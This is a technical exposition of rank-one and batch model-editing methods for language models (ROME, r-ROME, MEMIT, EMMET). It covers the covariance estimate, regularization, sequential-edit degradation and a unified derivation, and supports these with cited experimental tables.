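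(C + μI)⁻¹

Adding μI to C raises every eigenvalue by μ, so none of the reciprocals can exceed 1/μ. For ROME, this is equivalent to adding a penalty of μ‖Δ‖² to the objective, which discourages large changes to the weights as well as to the preserved outputs. When μ is very large, C has little effect, and the update approaches the one obtained by replacing C with the identity.

With μ = 0.1, the row in the example becomes about (0.58, 2.08). The unseen key now receives 0.17 of the residual instead of −1.4, the target key still receives exactly 1, and the sampled keys receive 0.58 and 0.79. This remedy, which statisticians call regularization, protects the sampled keys somewhat less but makes errors on other keys smaller.

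Gupta and colleagues needed a small regularization term for FastMEMIT on Llama-2 when they edited fewer than ten facts at a time using a small sample of keys. Without it, matrix inversions failed, and they take this as a sign that the sampled keys are highly correlated. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* adds 10⁻⁵ times the identity to the average second-moment matrix. Even for ROME, the effect of a fixed regularization weight μ depends on whether C is a sum or an average.

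### Why twice the minimum helps so much

A simple statistical model, in which the keys are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean zero, explains the large improvement between one and two times the minimum. Whitening with the true second-moment matrix makes the coordinates of a key uncorrelated, and we can choose the axes so that the first points along the whitened target key.

The constraint fixes the row's weight on the first coordinate. The formula then chooses the other weights to cancel as much of the first coordinate as it can across the sample. This amounts to a regression of the first coordinate on the others. Since the coordinates are truly uncorrelated, the right coefficients are all zero, and whatever the regression finds is noise. For N sampled keys with d entries each, the expected sum of the squared coefficients is (d − 1)/(N − d). The edit's expected disturbance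 on new text, relative to the lowest possible, is therefore

1 + (d − 1)/(N − d) = (N − 1)/(N − d)

This ratio grows without limit as N approaches d. It is about 2 when N is twice the minimum, 1.5 at three times and 1.1 at ten times. With 44 million keys it is almost exactly 1. The ratio does not depend on C, so it is the same whether a layer's eigenvalues are even or uneven.

Measuring an edit's disturbance on the same text used to compute C gives too low a figure. With twice the minimum number of keys, it underestimates the disturbance by a factor of about four, and the average for the sampled keys is only about half of the true minimum disturbance. Measuring on a separate sample of text avoids this bias.

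Real keys are neither normal nor independent. Keys from the same article are correlated, so a given number of tokens provides less information than the formula assumes. This may be why Llama-2 needs a larger multiple than the other models. If ROME's description is taken literally, its 100,000 vectors are 15.6 times the minimum for GPT-2 XL and 6.1 times the minimum for GPT-J, and the formula gives ratios of about 1.07 and 1.20. Following the description should therefore give usable results for single edits, even if it has the unit wrong.

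### Sequential edits and general ability

Gupta and colleagues did not test sequential editing, where each edit starts from the weights left by the last one, or measure how sample size affects the model's performance on other tasks. Both could require more text than single edits scored on CounterFact. In a single edit, a disturbance twice as large as necessary may be too small to reverse the model's preference on a neighborhood prompt. But if the squared disturbances of successive edits add up, the model will reach a given level of damage after half as many edits.

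Sequential editing can fail even with a large sample. Eskandar and colleagues used ROME with 100,000 Wikipedia samples to edit Llama-3-8B-Instruct on zsRE questions. The average of the reliability, generalization and locality scores fell from 0.97 after one edit to 0.54 after ten and 0.06 after 100. The experiment does not show how much sooner editing would have failed with a smaller sample.

### Which text to sample

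Wikipedia is a convenient source of factual prose, but the text a model receives in use may be very different. In *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models*, LLaDA-8B's paraphrase score was 2.6 points higher when the statistics came from masked text, which is the model's input while it generates an answer, than when they came from complete sentences.

To collect the masked statistics, the researchers took 100,000 chunks of up to 256 tokens from WikiText-103. They made two masked copies of each chunk, hiding a random 15 to 75 percent of the tokens. They then collected keys only at the positions that remained visible, because an edit reads its key from a visible subject. This gave about 5 million keys per layer. (The same "100,000" thus yields 5 million keys here and about 44 million in MEMIT, so a count of samples means little without their length.)

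Both versions of C used the same kind of source text, so the benefit came from matching the sample to how the model works. By the same reasoning, statistics for a model that mostly writes code should be computed from code, and those for a chat model from conversations. Eskandar and colleagues, however, edited a chat-tuned Llama model with statistics from Wikipedia. Conversations contain questions, instructions and formatting that encyclopedia articles rarely include, so the keys they produce may have large components in directions that C treats as rare. The LLaDA result makes it plausible that conversational text would help, but it comes from one model with an unusual way of generating text.

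If C is estimated only from conversations, it contains no information about keys that occur only in code, so an edit may badly disturb the layer's outputs for those keys. A sample that mixes conversations and code would protect both, each in proportion to its share of the sample.

### Computing cost

Gupta and colleagues report that the computation with the full sample takes 36 hours for GPT-J and about 40 hours for Llama-2-7B on one A6000. These totals cover the several layers that MEMIT edits. ROME edits only one layer, which takes 6 hours in GPT-J and 8 hours in Llama-2. At the same speed, a sample ten times the minimum would take about 80 seconds per layer in GPT-J, or 8 minutes for MEMIT's six layers.

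Newer hardware shortens the full computation, but the total still depends on how many layers it covers. Eskandar and colleagues give these estimates for Llama-3-8B-Instruct with 100,000 Wikipedia samples:

| Layer | H200 | A100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13 minutes | 34 minutes |
| 4 | 22 minutes | 52 minutes |
| 9 | 33 minutes | 75 minutes |
| 18 | 52 minutes | 117 minutes |
| 31 | 80 minutes | 178 minutes |
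| All 32 layers | about 25 hours | about 56 hours |

Later layers take longer because the text has to pass through all the layers before them. The software also rereads the whole collection for each layer, so the total for all 32 includes a lot of repeated work. A single pass could collect keys from every layer. Based on the table, it should take at most about 8 hours on an H200, if each additional layer adds no more than the 13 minutes that layer 0 takes by itself.

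Eskandar and colleagues count this preprocessing as a disadvantage of methods that use C, since their own method, LOKI, computes its constraint from the weights and needs no text sample. With the preprocessing time spread over 600 edits on an H200, MEMIT is 9.1 times slower per edit than LOKI if the preprocessing covers all 32 layers, but only 1.4 times slower if it covers just the five layers that MEMIT changes. A ROME edit at layer 5, the setting they use for this model, would need about 24 minutes of preprocessing. A sample of ten times the minimum would reduce that to seconds, so the time needed to compute C is a weak reason to avoid it for single edits.

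## How much does the optimality guarantee cover in a working model?

Even with a well-estimated C, the derivation proves only that, among all matrices that return v∗ for k∗, ROME's matrix changes the edited layer's outputs for the sampled keys by the smallest total squared amount. The proof takes k∗ and v∗ as given and covers nothing beyond that layer's output. Only experiments can show whether the edited model answers "Paris" to a reworded question and still places Seattle's other landmarks in Seattle.

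The guarantee holds equally at every layer, but edits do not work equally well at every layer. He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions*, applied ROME to GPT-J at several depths and scored the edits on 100 CounterFact records:

| Edited layer | Efficacy | Paraphrase | Neighborhood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100.0 | 99.5 | 76.3 |
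| 10 | 100.0 | 98.5 | 69.3 |
| 15 | 97.0 | 92.5 | 65.6 |
| 20 | 94.0 | 73.0 | 65.6 |

By ROME's measure, each of these edits was the best possible in its layer for its target pair. The differences come from parts of the process the proof does not cover.

### A small total can hide a large change

For a target key of average leverage in GPT-2 XL, the mean squared cross-talk coefficient is 1/6,400, so the squared coefficients add up to about 6,900 over 44 million sampled keys. The total would be the same if 6,900 keys received the edit in full and the rest received none of it. If another landmark occurs 20 times in the sample, those 20 keys would account for less than 0.3 percent of the total even if the edit moved each of their outputs by the full residual. A low total is therefore weak evidence about how much the edit affects any particular neighbor.

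In *Keys to Robust Edits*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024) searched for badly affected neighbors in Llama-2. They used kᵀC⁻¹k∗, the numerator of the cross-talk coefficient, to compare the keys of CounterFact subjects with the keys at about 80 million tokens of Wikipedia text. The closest unrelated match for Michael Jordan, with a score of 3,899, was a passage about career assists whose last word was "Kobe". For the BMW Z3, it was a passage about a race whose last words were "The Toyota Celica".

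Dividing such a score by the leverage of the target key gives the coefficient. At the average leverage for Llama-2-7B, which is about 11,000 if C is an average, an edit to Michael Jordan would move the output at "Kobe" by about a third of the residual. A target key with higher leverage would move it less. These are the worst matches in a very large collection, so they do not measure typical cross-talk, but they involve the kind of related subject that appears in neighborhood prompts.

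### From layer outputs to answers

All cross-talk points along the residual r, the direction that gradient descent found to make the new object likely. When the coefficient is positive, cross-talk from the Space Needle edit pushes other subjects toward Paris. The squared error depends only on the length of that shift, though a shift of the same length in another direction might hardly affect the answer.

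In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) tested how the effect of adding a vector to the hidden state depends on the vector's direction, using a 12-layer model with the architecture of GPT-2 small. He added vectors of equal relative length and measured what fraction of the resulting change's length at the top of the model lay in the 64 directions that best distinguish the output tokens. The fraction expected by chance is 0.29. For random vectors and vectors along directions that the model uses internally, the fraction stayed close to that level (0.23 to 0.30) at every depth. For vectors pointing toward a particular output token, it rose from 0.27 in the early layers to 0.43 in the late ones.

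Small shifts matter because the model often gives the correct answer only slightly more probability than the alternative. Meng and colleagues found that for GPT-J on neighborhood prompts, the correct object was on average 7.3 percentage points more probable than the new one before a ROME edit and 5.2 points more probable after it. The margin shrank by more than a quarter, while the neighborhood score fell only from 83.0 to 78.9.

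Edits that are each optimal in their own layer can also perform poorly when combined. He et al. computed six ROME edits for the same fact, each in a different layer of the unedited model, and installed them together. The neighborhood score was 17.0, compared with 76.3 for the edit at layer 5 alone. Each update was designed to supply the whole change by itself, so installing all six applied the change several times over.

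The researchers made the copies to help with questions that chain two facts. Suppose an edit states that the tallest building in the world is the Eiffel Tower. The right answer to "Which country is the tallest building in the world located in?" is then France, but the edited model may answer "Eiffel Tower". After edits at layer 5, the model answered 85 such questions correctly. When the researchers removed the edited answer from the candidates, the number rose to 121. The edited answer had therefore blocked the right one in 30 percent of those 121 cases, compared with 3 percent in the unedited model. The target value causes this problem by promoting the new object too strongly. A better choice of C would not fix it, because every matrix that meets the constraint produces the same output at k∗.

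Another kind of chained question fails because the target key may never appear. After edits at layer 5, such as one that moved the Burj Khalifa to Spain, GPT-J correctly answered 79.7 percent of direct questions but only 3.9 percent of questions that identified the subject indirectly, for example as the tallest building in the world. If the model works out which building is meant only after layer 5, no token has the Burj Khalifa's key at layer 5, where the edit was made. Editing layer 20 instead raised accuracy on indirect questions to 10.0 percent but lowered it on direct questions to 28.1 percent.

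### The averaged key belongs to no actual prompt

The equality constraint applies to the average of the subject's keys over several random texts. For each key, the update adds a multiple of the full residual to the layer's output. Because this multiple is linear in the key, it averages exactly 1 over those texts, but it is above 1 for some and below 1 for others. For a new prompt, it may be much lower than 1.

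The largest gap occurs when the subject is the first token of the prompt. A first token has no earlier text to attend to, and Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing*, found that its key in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J differs greatly from the keys the same word has later in a text. They used the averaged key throughout the formula, as the algebra requires, and tested facts whose one-word subjects almost always came first in the prompt. Only 5.2 percent of the edits worked in GPT-2 XL and 30.6 percent in GPT-J. With the same edited weights, all the edits worked when they put a random text in front of each test prompt.

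Other changes to the prompt also move the key. Yan and colleagues measured the whitened similarity between a subject's original key and its key under various changes, on a scale where an unchanged key scores 1. Rephrasing the subject generally reduced the similarity to below 0.4, and adding a long unrelated context reduced it to between 0.2 and 0.9. The edits failed accordingly. In Llama-2-7B, the new object was the model's top answer for every original prompt, for 89.8 percent of prompts with a long context, and for 61.0 percent of prompts with a rephrased subject. An edit that moved Slovenia to Antarctica, for instance, could fail for "Republic of Slovenia". (Scrambling the tokens of the name reduced success to 13.0 percent, but a scrambled name need not refer to the subject at all.)

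Keys also depend more on wording in later layers, which helps explain why the paraphrase scores in the first table fall. He et al. found that the cosine similarity between the subject's keys in the original and reworded prompts fell from about 0.80 at layer 5 of GPT-J to about 0.50 at layer 25.

An edit can make the outputs for different contexts less alike. If two contexts have coefficients of 0.6 and 0.9, the edit adds 0.6r to one output and 0.9r to the other, which changes the difference between them by 0.3r. *Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models* (2025) reports that the distances between a subject's value vectors in different contexts grew after edits with MEMIT.

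### What ROME's 2022 scores test

The 2022 scores given earlier for GPT-2 XL were 89.2 for ROME and 65.1 for fine-tuning. On GPT-J, which Meng and colleagues tested on 2,000 records, the gap was much wider:

| GPT-J | Efficacy | Paraphrase | Neighborhood | Score S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 16.3 | 18.6 | 83.0 | 23.6 |
| Fine-tuning | 100.0 | 96.6 | 10.3 | 25.5 |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on weight changes | 99.6 | 47.9 | 78.6 | 68.7 |
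| ROME | 99.9 | 99.1 | 78.9 | 91.5 |

Plain fine-tuning is a weak baseline here. Fine-tuning that limits how far each weight can move does much better, scoring 68.7 on GPT-J and 66.9 on GPT-2 XL, though it generalizes poorly to paraphrases. Fifteen volunteers compared text from this constrained version with text from ROME for 50 edited facts. They were 1.8 times more likely to judge ROME's text more consistent with the new fact, but they found it somewhat less fluent. The automatic fluency scores for the two methods were almost the same.

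These scores test the whole procedure, but each depends on a different mix of its parts. Efficacy mainly tests the target value, since the constraint fixes the output at k∗ whatever C is. The paraphrase score depends heavily on whether the subject's key stays close to k∗ when the wording changes. The neighborhood score most directly tests the least-squares formula, since C⁻¹ determines how much of the edit each neighbor receives, though it also depends on v∗, which sets the length and direction of r.

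The comparison with fine-tuning changes all of these at once, so it cannot show how much the optimality of the update contributes. A test of the formula has to keep the target pair fixed and change only the update. The LLaDA experiment did this by replacing C with the identity. Its three scores, combined in the usual way, give 72.9 with the identity and 76.3 with C computed from ordinary text, so the second-moment matrix added about 3.4 points in that model. The target pair and the restriction to a rank-one change accounted for most of the score.

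### A comparison with one spare neuron

In September 2026, Oskin compared the rank-one update with a simpler edit that rewrites a single neuron. Both were used to install the rule "after token A, say token B" in his 12-layer model, for randomly chosen pairs of common tokens. He picked the neuron with the smallest activation on ordinary text, so that overwriting it would lose little. Its new incoming weights came from the layer's average input when A is the current token, measured relative to other tokens. Its new outgoing weights pointed toward B in the model's output embedding. Neither set of weights required gradient descent.

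Both methods edited layer 10, and Oskin varied the strength of each. He measured how much each edit increased the loss on held-out text, in nats (the unit for loss computed with natural logarithms). The last column gives B's rank after the edit divided by its rank before, at positions without A. A value below 1 means the edit also promoted B where it should not have.

| Edit | B's rank after A | Added loss (nats) | B's rank elsewhere, after / before |
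|---|---|---|---|
| One spare neuron | top ten | 0.0016 | 1.02 |
| Rank-one update, value from the output embedding | top ten | 0.0681 | 0.81 |
| Rank-one update, value from gradient descent | first | 0.611 | 0.80 |

Reaching the top ten incurred a penalty about 40 times as large with the rank-one update as with the spare neuron. Part of the neuron's advantage came from a threshold that keeps it inactive when A is absent. Oskin gives the neuron's penalty without the threshold as 0.0032 nats, which would still be about one-twentieth of the update's.

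The second and third rows use the same formula with different target values. The value from gradient descent raised perplexity, the exponential of the loss, by 84 percent, compared with 7 percent for the value from the output embedding. It also moved B to first place, so the two edits did not achieve the same result. Still, the difference in perplexity fits the derivation, in which the minimum disturbance grows with the squared length of the residual r. The formula minimizes the disturbance for a given r, but it cannot make r smaller. Oskin also tested the effect of C⁻¹ by replacing it with the identity, which promoted B about seventy times as far at positions without A.

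The proof that ROME's update is optimal compares changes to the projection matrix with the keys held fixed, so the neuron's lower loss does not contradict it. Rewriting a neuron's incoming weights changes the keys themselves, by creating an entry that is large after A and close to zero elsewhere. If one recomputed C with this new entry, ROME's formula would also put most of its update there, because the entry would be close to zero in ordinary keys.

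It is unclear how far the result applies to facts. A rule about one token is simpler than a fact about the Space Needle, whose name the model has to assemble from several tokens, and the comparison included no paraphrases or related subjects. Unlike ROME, the spare-neuron method also uses up a neuron with each edit.

### Two versions of the key in the original code

The formula for Δ uses k∗ in the residual, in the row and twice in the denominator, and it must be the same vector each time. *Rebuilding ROME*, by Gupta and colleagues, showed that the original code used the averaged key k∗ in some places and the key from the bare prompt, k₀, in others. The denominator became k∗ᵀC⁻¹k₀, the dot product of two different whitened keys, which can be negative or close to zero. The correct denominator is the squared length of one whitened key, so it is always positive. In the three-key example, the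 target key (1, 0) gives a denominator of 2/3. If the bare key is (0.6, 1), the mixed denominator is 1/15, so the update is ten times as large for the same residual. If the bare key is (0.4, 1), the mixed denominator is −1/15. The faulty update still satisfies Ŵk₀ = v∗ whenever the denominator is not zero, so a test on the bare prompt could succeed while the rest of the model broke down.

For most subjects the two keys are similar and the fault does little harm, but the keys can be almost unrelated when the subject is the prompt's first token. In GPT-2 XL, Yang and colleagues found that the denominator averaged 0.04 for edits that made the model collapse and 9.60 for normal edits. A single edit could raise the model's perplexity from 69 to more than 26,000. The corrected version, r-ROME, uses the averaged key throughout and avoids these collapses. On 5,000 separate edits to GPT-J, it raised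 the overall score from 89.3 to 92.2 and the neighborhood score from 75.8 to 80.6. On GPT-2 XL the overall score hardly changed, so the fault does not undermine the 2022 results for single edits.

### Why successive edits break the guarantee

As the comparison with Broyden's method showed, a second ROME edit usually changes the output set by the first, because C does not contain the first edit's key and so changing that key's output carries no penalty. C otherwise stays up to date, because the keys at the edited layer depend only on weights before the projection matrix.

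In the two-dimensional example from the start, a second edit can make the first inexact. The preserved keys were (2, 0) and (0, 1), and the first edit made (1, 1) return (3, 1). The edited matrix returns (−0.2, −1) for the key (1, −1). A second edit that changes this output to (−0.2, 1) has the residual (0, 2), and the row that multiplies incoming keys is (0.2, −0.8). The dot product of this row with the first target key is −0.6, so the output for (1, 1) moves from (3, 1) to (3, −0.2).

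An update using the row (0.5, −0.5) would have made the second edit without changing the first, because the row's dot product with (1, 1) is zero. But it would disturb the preserved keys by 5 in total, compared with 3.2 for ROME's update, so minimizing ROME's objective selects the update that damages the first edit. Later methods address this by adding keys from earlier edits to the objective.

Damage to other facts accumulates too. Each new edit uses the model's current outputs as its standard, so it tends to preserve errors from earlier edits. ROME minimizes the disturbance from each edit but does not limit the total distance from the original model.

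The MEMIT paper tested 10,000 successive ROME edits on GPT-J. Meng and colleagues used true facts from zsRE, counted an answer as correct only if it was the model's top prediction, and measured specificity as accuracy on unrelated facts:

| GPT-J on zsRE | Efficacy | Paraphrase | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 26.4 | 25.8 | 27.0 |
| After 10,000 successive ROME edits | 21.0 | 19.6 | 0.9 |

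The model got fewer of the 10,000 facts right after the edits than before, and its accuracy on unrelated facts fell almost to zero. Making 10,000 edits on CounterFact left the efficacy, paraphrase and neighborhood scores at about 50, as happens when C comes from too little text. ROME performed well up to 10 edits but was already degrading at 32.

Average cross-talk is too small to explain the early decline. At the average leverage for GPT-J, a typical coefficient is about 1/128. If the shifts from different edits were independent and equally large, 32 of them would move an ordinary output by about 4 percent of one residual, and 10,000 would move it by about 78 percent. Related subjects receive far more cross-talk than average, which could account for some of the early losses. The mixed keys are another likely cause, since the test predates the fix to the code.

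Gupta and colleagues provide evidence for the second cause. They made 5,000 successive CounterFact edits to GPT-J with each version of the code:

| Code | Efficacy | Paraphrase | Neighborhood | Score S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 62.4 | 59.1 | 52.1 | 57.5 |
| r-ROME | 97.9 | 96.2 | 59.5 | 80.2 |

Much of the collapse therefore came from the code. But successive edits still lowered r-ROME's neighborhood score by 21 points from 80.6, its score when each edit started from a fresh model. After successive edits, the correct object was on average only 0.16 percentage points more probable than the new one on neighborhood prompts.

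The edited facts lasted better than those the model learned in training because they started with a much larger margin. Right after a single r-ROME edit, the new object is on average 98 percentage points more probable than the old one. After 5,000 edits the margin was still 72 points, enough to pass the efficacy test even though the outputs had moved away from their exact targets. Facts learned in training have much smaller margins, so the same cross-talk reverses more of them. Gupta and colleagues also report that r-ROME's updates keep growing as edits accumulate and that the model's performance on other tasks still declines.

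## How do ROME, MEMIT and EMMET follow from one objective?

Successive ROME edits damage each other because the formula for each edit doesn't account for the others. MEMIT avoids this by solving for many facts at once. Its formula looks so different from ROME's that many researchers thought the two were separate algorithms. In *A Unified Framework for Model Editing*, Gupta and colleagues derive both from a single objective, along with a third method they call EMMET (Equality-constrained Mass Model Editing in a Transformer).

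They name the problem the preservation-memorization objective. Suppose an editor wants to write n facts into one projection matrix. The target keys form the columns of a matrix K_E, and the new values form the columns of V_E. The edited matrix Ŵ then has two jobs:

- Preservation: keep ŴK₀ close to W₀K₀, the present outputs for the preserved keys.
- Memorization: make ŴK_E equal to V_E, or at least close to it.

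Let R = V_E − W₀K_E, which has one fact's residual in each column. In terms of the update Δ, preservation means a small ‖ΔK₀‖², and memorization means that ΔK_E should reach R. The three methods make different choices about the second job:

| Method | Facts per update | Memorization |
|---|---|---|
| ROME | one | exact |
| EMMET | many | exact |
| MEMIT | many | penalty on the squared error |

### Preserving outputs instead of stored values

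To derive both ROME and MEMIT, Meng and colleagues assume that the trained weights W₀ are the least-squares optimum for some stored values V. Subtracting the old normal equations, W₀C = VK₀ᵀ, from the new ones then eliminates V. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) still derives the update this way.

If W₀ is not at the optimum, V stays in the answer. Let G = VK₀ᵀ − W₀C, which is zero only at the optimum. Minimizing the squared errors on the old and new pairs together then gives

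Δ = (RK_Eᵀ + G)(C + K_EK_Eᵀ)⁻¹

The term G does not depend on the new facts. With no facts to add, the update would be GC⁻¹, which moves the weights the rest of the way to the best fit if training stopped short of it. In the one-number example from the start, the keys 1 and 2 should return 3 and 5, and the best w is 2.6. If training had stopped at 2.5, G would be 13 − 12.5 = 0.5, and the update would add 0.5/5 = 0.1 to w even with no new facts.

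Nobody can calculate G for a real model, because the stored values are unknown. Gupta and colleagues' objective replaces V with W₀K₀, which makes G zero for every W₀. The one-constraint Lagrangian then gives ROME's formula with no assumption about how training ended. The published formulas for ROME and MEMIT are therefore sound even if the premise of their original derivations is false.

### EMMET: many exact equations

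With n facts, the Lagrangian needs a vector of multipliers for each one. If these vectors are the columns of Λ, setting the gradient to zero gives

ΔC = ΛK_Eᵀ

so Δ = ΛK_EᵀC⁻¹. The conditions ΔK_E = R then require Λ(K_EᵀC⁻¹K_E) = R. Writing D for the n × n matrix in parentheses, and assuming that it has an inverse, we get

Δ = RD⁻¹K_EᵀC⁻¹, with D = K_EᵀC⁻¹K_E

The diagonal entries of D are the leverages of the target keys. Each off-diagonal entry is the dot product of two whitened target keys, so it measures how much the two edits would interfere. If all the whitened target keys were orthogonal, D would be diagonal and EMMET's update would be the sum of n separate ROME edits. Otherwise, D⁻¹ adjusts each edit for the effects of the others.

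With a single fact, K_E is the column k∗, R is the residual r, and D is the number s. The formula becomes r k∗ᵀC⁻¹/s, which is ROME's update.

In the three-key example, ROME's edit sent (1, 0) to (3, 0) and moved the output for (0, 1) by −1, with a total disturbance of 6. Suppose we also require (0, 1) to keep its old output, by adding it as a second "fact" with a residual of zero. The target keys are now the two coordinate unit vectors, so K_E is the identity matrix and Δ = R. This is the "more obvious edit" from before, with a disturbance of 8. An extra equation can never lower the minimum disturbance, because it can only remove candidate edits.

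EMMET's minimum disturbance is tr(RD⁻¹Rᵀ), which reduces to ‖r‖²/s for one fact. It grows quickly when similar keys need different values. For two target keys with the same leverage s and a whitened cosine of 0.9, the disturbance is about 1.05‖r‖²/s if both outputs must change by r, slightly more than for one edit. If one output must change by r and the other by −r, it is 20‖r‖²/s.

### MEMIT: a penalty instead of an equation

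MEMIT drops the conditions and minimizes a weighted sum of the two errors:

λ‖ΔK₀‖² + ‖ΔK_E − R‖²

The number λ sets the weight on preservation. No multipliers are necessary. Setting the gradient to zero gives λΔC + (ΔK_E − R)K_Eᵀ = 0, and collecting the terms in Δ gives

Δ = RK_Eᵀ(λC + K_EK_Eᵀ)⁻¹

To compare this with EMMET, multiply K_EᵀC⁻¹ by the matrix in parentheses. The product is λK_Eᵀ + DK_Eᵀ, or (λI + D)K_Eᵀ. MEMIT's update is therefore also

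Δ = R(λI + D)⁻¹K_EᵀC⁻¹

The only difference from EMMET is the λ added to the diagonal of D. As λ shrinks toward zero, MEMIT turns into EMMET, provided that D has an inverse. (The limit is easier to see in this form. With λ = 0 and fewer facts than key entries, the matrix in the first form has no inverse.)

### A single MEMIT edit is a weaker ROME edit

For one fact, the Sherman-Morrison identity gives the inverse directly. It is a general formula for inverting the sum of a matrix and an outer product, and here it reads

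(λC + k∗k∗ᵀ)⁻¹ = C⁻¹/λ − C⁻¹k∗k∗ᵀC⁻¹ / (λ(λ + s))

Multiplying on the left by k∗ᵀ gives k∗ᵀC⁻¹ times 1/λ − s/(λ(λ + s)), which simplifies to 1/(λ + s). So

Δ(MEMIT) = r k∗ᵀC⁻¹ / (λ + s) = s/(λ + s) × Δ(ROME)

The ROME and MEMIT updates point in the same direction, but MEMIT's is smaller. It equals ROME's update multiplied by the shrinkage factor s/(λ + s), so the two match in the limit λ = 0. MEMIT supplies this fraction of the residual at the target key, and its squared disturbance to the preserved keys is ROME's multiplied by the square of the factor.

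For GPT-J, Meng and colleagues set λ to 15,000 and take C as the average E[kkᵀ]. With that C, the leverage of the tokens in the corpus averages 16,384, the length of a key. The factor at that leverage is

16,384 / (15,000 + 16,384) ≈ 0.52

By this calculation, a MEMIT edit in one layer would move the output about halfway to its target for a token of average leverage. Names may well have more leverage, and at four times the average the edit would move the output 81% of the way. In GPT-2 XL, whose keys have only 6,400 entries, the same λ would move it 30% of the way at average leverage.

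Meng and colleagues' tests of λ on GPT-J fit the formula. As λ rose, the model kept more of its behavior on neighboring facts and wrote more fluently, while efficacy and paraphrase scores fell. The overall score peaked at about 10,000. The factor for a token of average leverage passes one half at λ = 16,384, so changes in λ should begin to matter around there.

### What the penalty does to overlapping facts

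In a batch, soft memorization changes both the direction and the strength of the update. Each eigenvector of D, with eigenvalue μ, represents a combination of the facts, and MEMIT supplies a fraction μ/(λ + μ) of the residual for that combination.

For the earlier pair of keys with a whitened cosine of 0.9, the eigenvalues are 1.9s for the part the two residuals share and 0.1s for the difference between them. If λ equals s, MEMIT would write half the residual of a single edit. For the pair, it writes 66 percent of the shared part and only 9 percent of the difference. MEMIT therefore writes little of what distinguishes two similar subjects, while EMMET writes all of it, however much that changes the outputs for the preserved keys.

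Baghel, Jordan and colleagues (2025), in *Resolving UnderEdit & OverEdit with Iterative & Neighbor-Assisted Model Editing*, found that MEMIT often falls short of its own targets. They wrote 1,000 CounterFact facts at a time into GPT-2 XL. When they placed the ideal hidden state in the model by hand, the perplexity of the new objects was 1.04, close to the perfect score of 1. With the edited weights it was 11,361. The targets were good, but the weights didn't produce them. (Perplexity here is an average over facts, so a few very bad ones can dominate it.)

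Their remedy is to run MEMIT again on the result. The table gives the percentage of prompts on which the right object was the model's top prediction:

| Model and passes | Editing prompt | Paraphrase | Neighborhood |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, one pass | 79.0 | 22.0 | 75.0 |
| GPT-2 XL, four passes | 99.7 | 35.7 | 68.7 |
| GPT-J, one pass | 99.0 | 75.0 | 69.3 |
| GPT-J, two passes | 99.3 | 80.7 | 66.3 |

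The penalty is a more likely cause of the shortfall than the rank-one approximation errors that Baghel and colleagues suggest. Low rank cannot be the reason, since ROME's rank-one update reaches its target exactly and a batch update can have a rank as high as the number of facts. The penalty would also explain why the model with shorter keys falls further short.

It also explains why repeating MEMIT helps. In one layer with fixed keys and targets, each pass multiplies the remaining residual by λ(λI + D)⁻¹. The residual shrinks toward zero, and the sum of the updates slowly converges to the EMMET update, RD⁻¹K_EᵀC⁻¹. Baghel and colleagues also look for new targets on each pass and edit several layers, so their procedure only approximates this. The lower neighborhood accuracy comes from the larger update. The damage was much greater in Llama-2, where the model collapsed on the second pass and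 accuracy on the editing prompts fell from 91.7 to 14.3 percent.

### Spreading an edit over several layers

MEMIT as published also divides each edit among several layers. Gupta and colleagues point out that this division is a separate algorithm that works with any of the three formulas.

Meng and colleagues begin by finding a hidden state z for the last layer of the range that would make the model state the new fact. They limit the change from the current hidden state h to three quarters of h's length in GPT-J, which also keeps the residual from growing too large. They then edit the layers in ascending order. When m layers remain, including the current one, that layer receives

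(z − h) / m

as its residual. In GPT-J the range is layers 3 to 8, so layer 3 receives a sixth of the gap, layer 4 a fifth of what is left, and layer 8 everything still missing. After each edit the software runs the model again, because a change in one layer alters the keys and hidden states above it. If every layer delivered its whole share, the gap would close exactly at the top of the range. This is how spreading differs from installing six complete ROME edits, which did so much damage in He and colleagues' experiment.

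Recomputing the gap also makes up for part of the shrinkage. Suppose each of the six layers delivers only 52 percent of the share of the gap assigned to it, and its contribution reaches layer 8 unchanged. The fraction of the gap left at the end is the product of (1 − 0.52/m) for m from 6 down to 1, which is about 0.21. The six layers together would cover 79 percent of the gap, compared with 52 percent for one layer. Real layers respond to one another, so this is only a rough guide.

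Results for Llama-2 fit this account. Gupta and colleagues made 1,000 single edits with each formula, first in one layer and then spread over five:

| Llama-2-7B | Paraphrase | Neighborhood |
|---|---|---|
| ROME, one layer | 96.70 | 80.79 |
| MEMIT, one layer | 91.70 | 82.83 |
| ROME, five layers | 98.10 | 77.59 |
| MEMIT, five layers | 97.99 | 77.80 |

When the edit is made in one layer, MEMIT scores lower on paraphrases and higher on neighbors, as expected of a weaker edit. When the edit is spread over five layers, the two formulas give almost the same scores.

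Spreading the edit across several layers matters more for large batches. With a single layer, MEMIT worked for batches of up to 1,024 facts in GPT-2 XL, 256 in Llama-2 and 4,096 in GPT-J. Beyond those sizes, doing so gave better results in the two GPT models but not in Llama-2.

Dividing the residual also introduces errors into the weights. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) derive an upper bound on these errors in *Rethinking Residual Distribution in Locate-then-Edit Model Editing*. The bound increases with batch size, the number of successive edits, and the distance over which the residual is distributed. They propose editing only the first and last layers of the range and computing a residual for each directly. The actual errors may not grow as the bound does, but the bound is a reason to test MEMIT's equal shares against other schemes.

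### One fact, one layer

Gupta and colleagues edited only one layer per model, layer 17 in GPT-2 XL and layer 5 in the other two, to compare the objectives alone. They made 1,000 separate CounterFact edits with each formula, using r-ROME, the corrected code.

| Model | Formula | Efficacy | Paraphrase | Neighborhood | Score S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | ROME | 100.0 | 97.90 | 75.31 | 89.57 |
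| GPT-2 XL | MEMIT | 100.0 | 97.85 | 75.21 | 89.51 |
| GPT-J | ROME | 100.0 | 97.25 | 81.94 | 92.34 |
| GPT-J | MEMIT | 100.0 | 97.05 | 82.06 | 92.34 |
| Llama-2 | ROME | 100.0 | 96.70 | 80.79 | 91.69 |
| Llama-2 | MEMIT | 99.6 | 91.70 | 82.83 | 90.86 |

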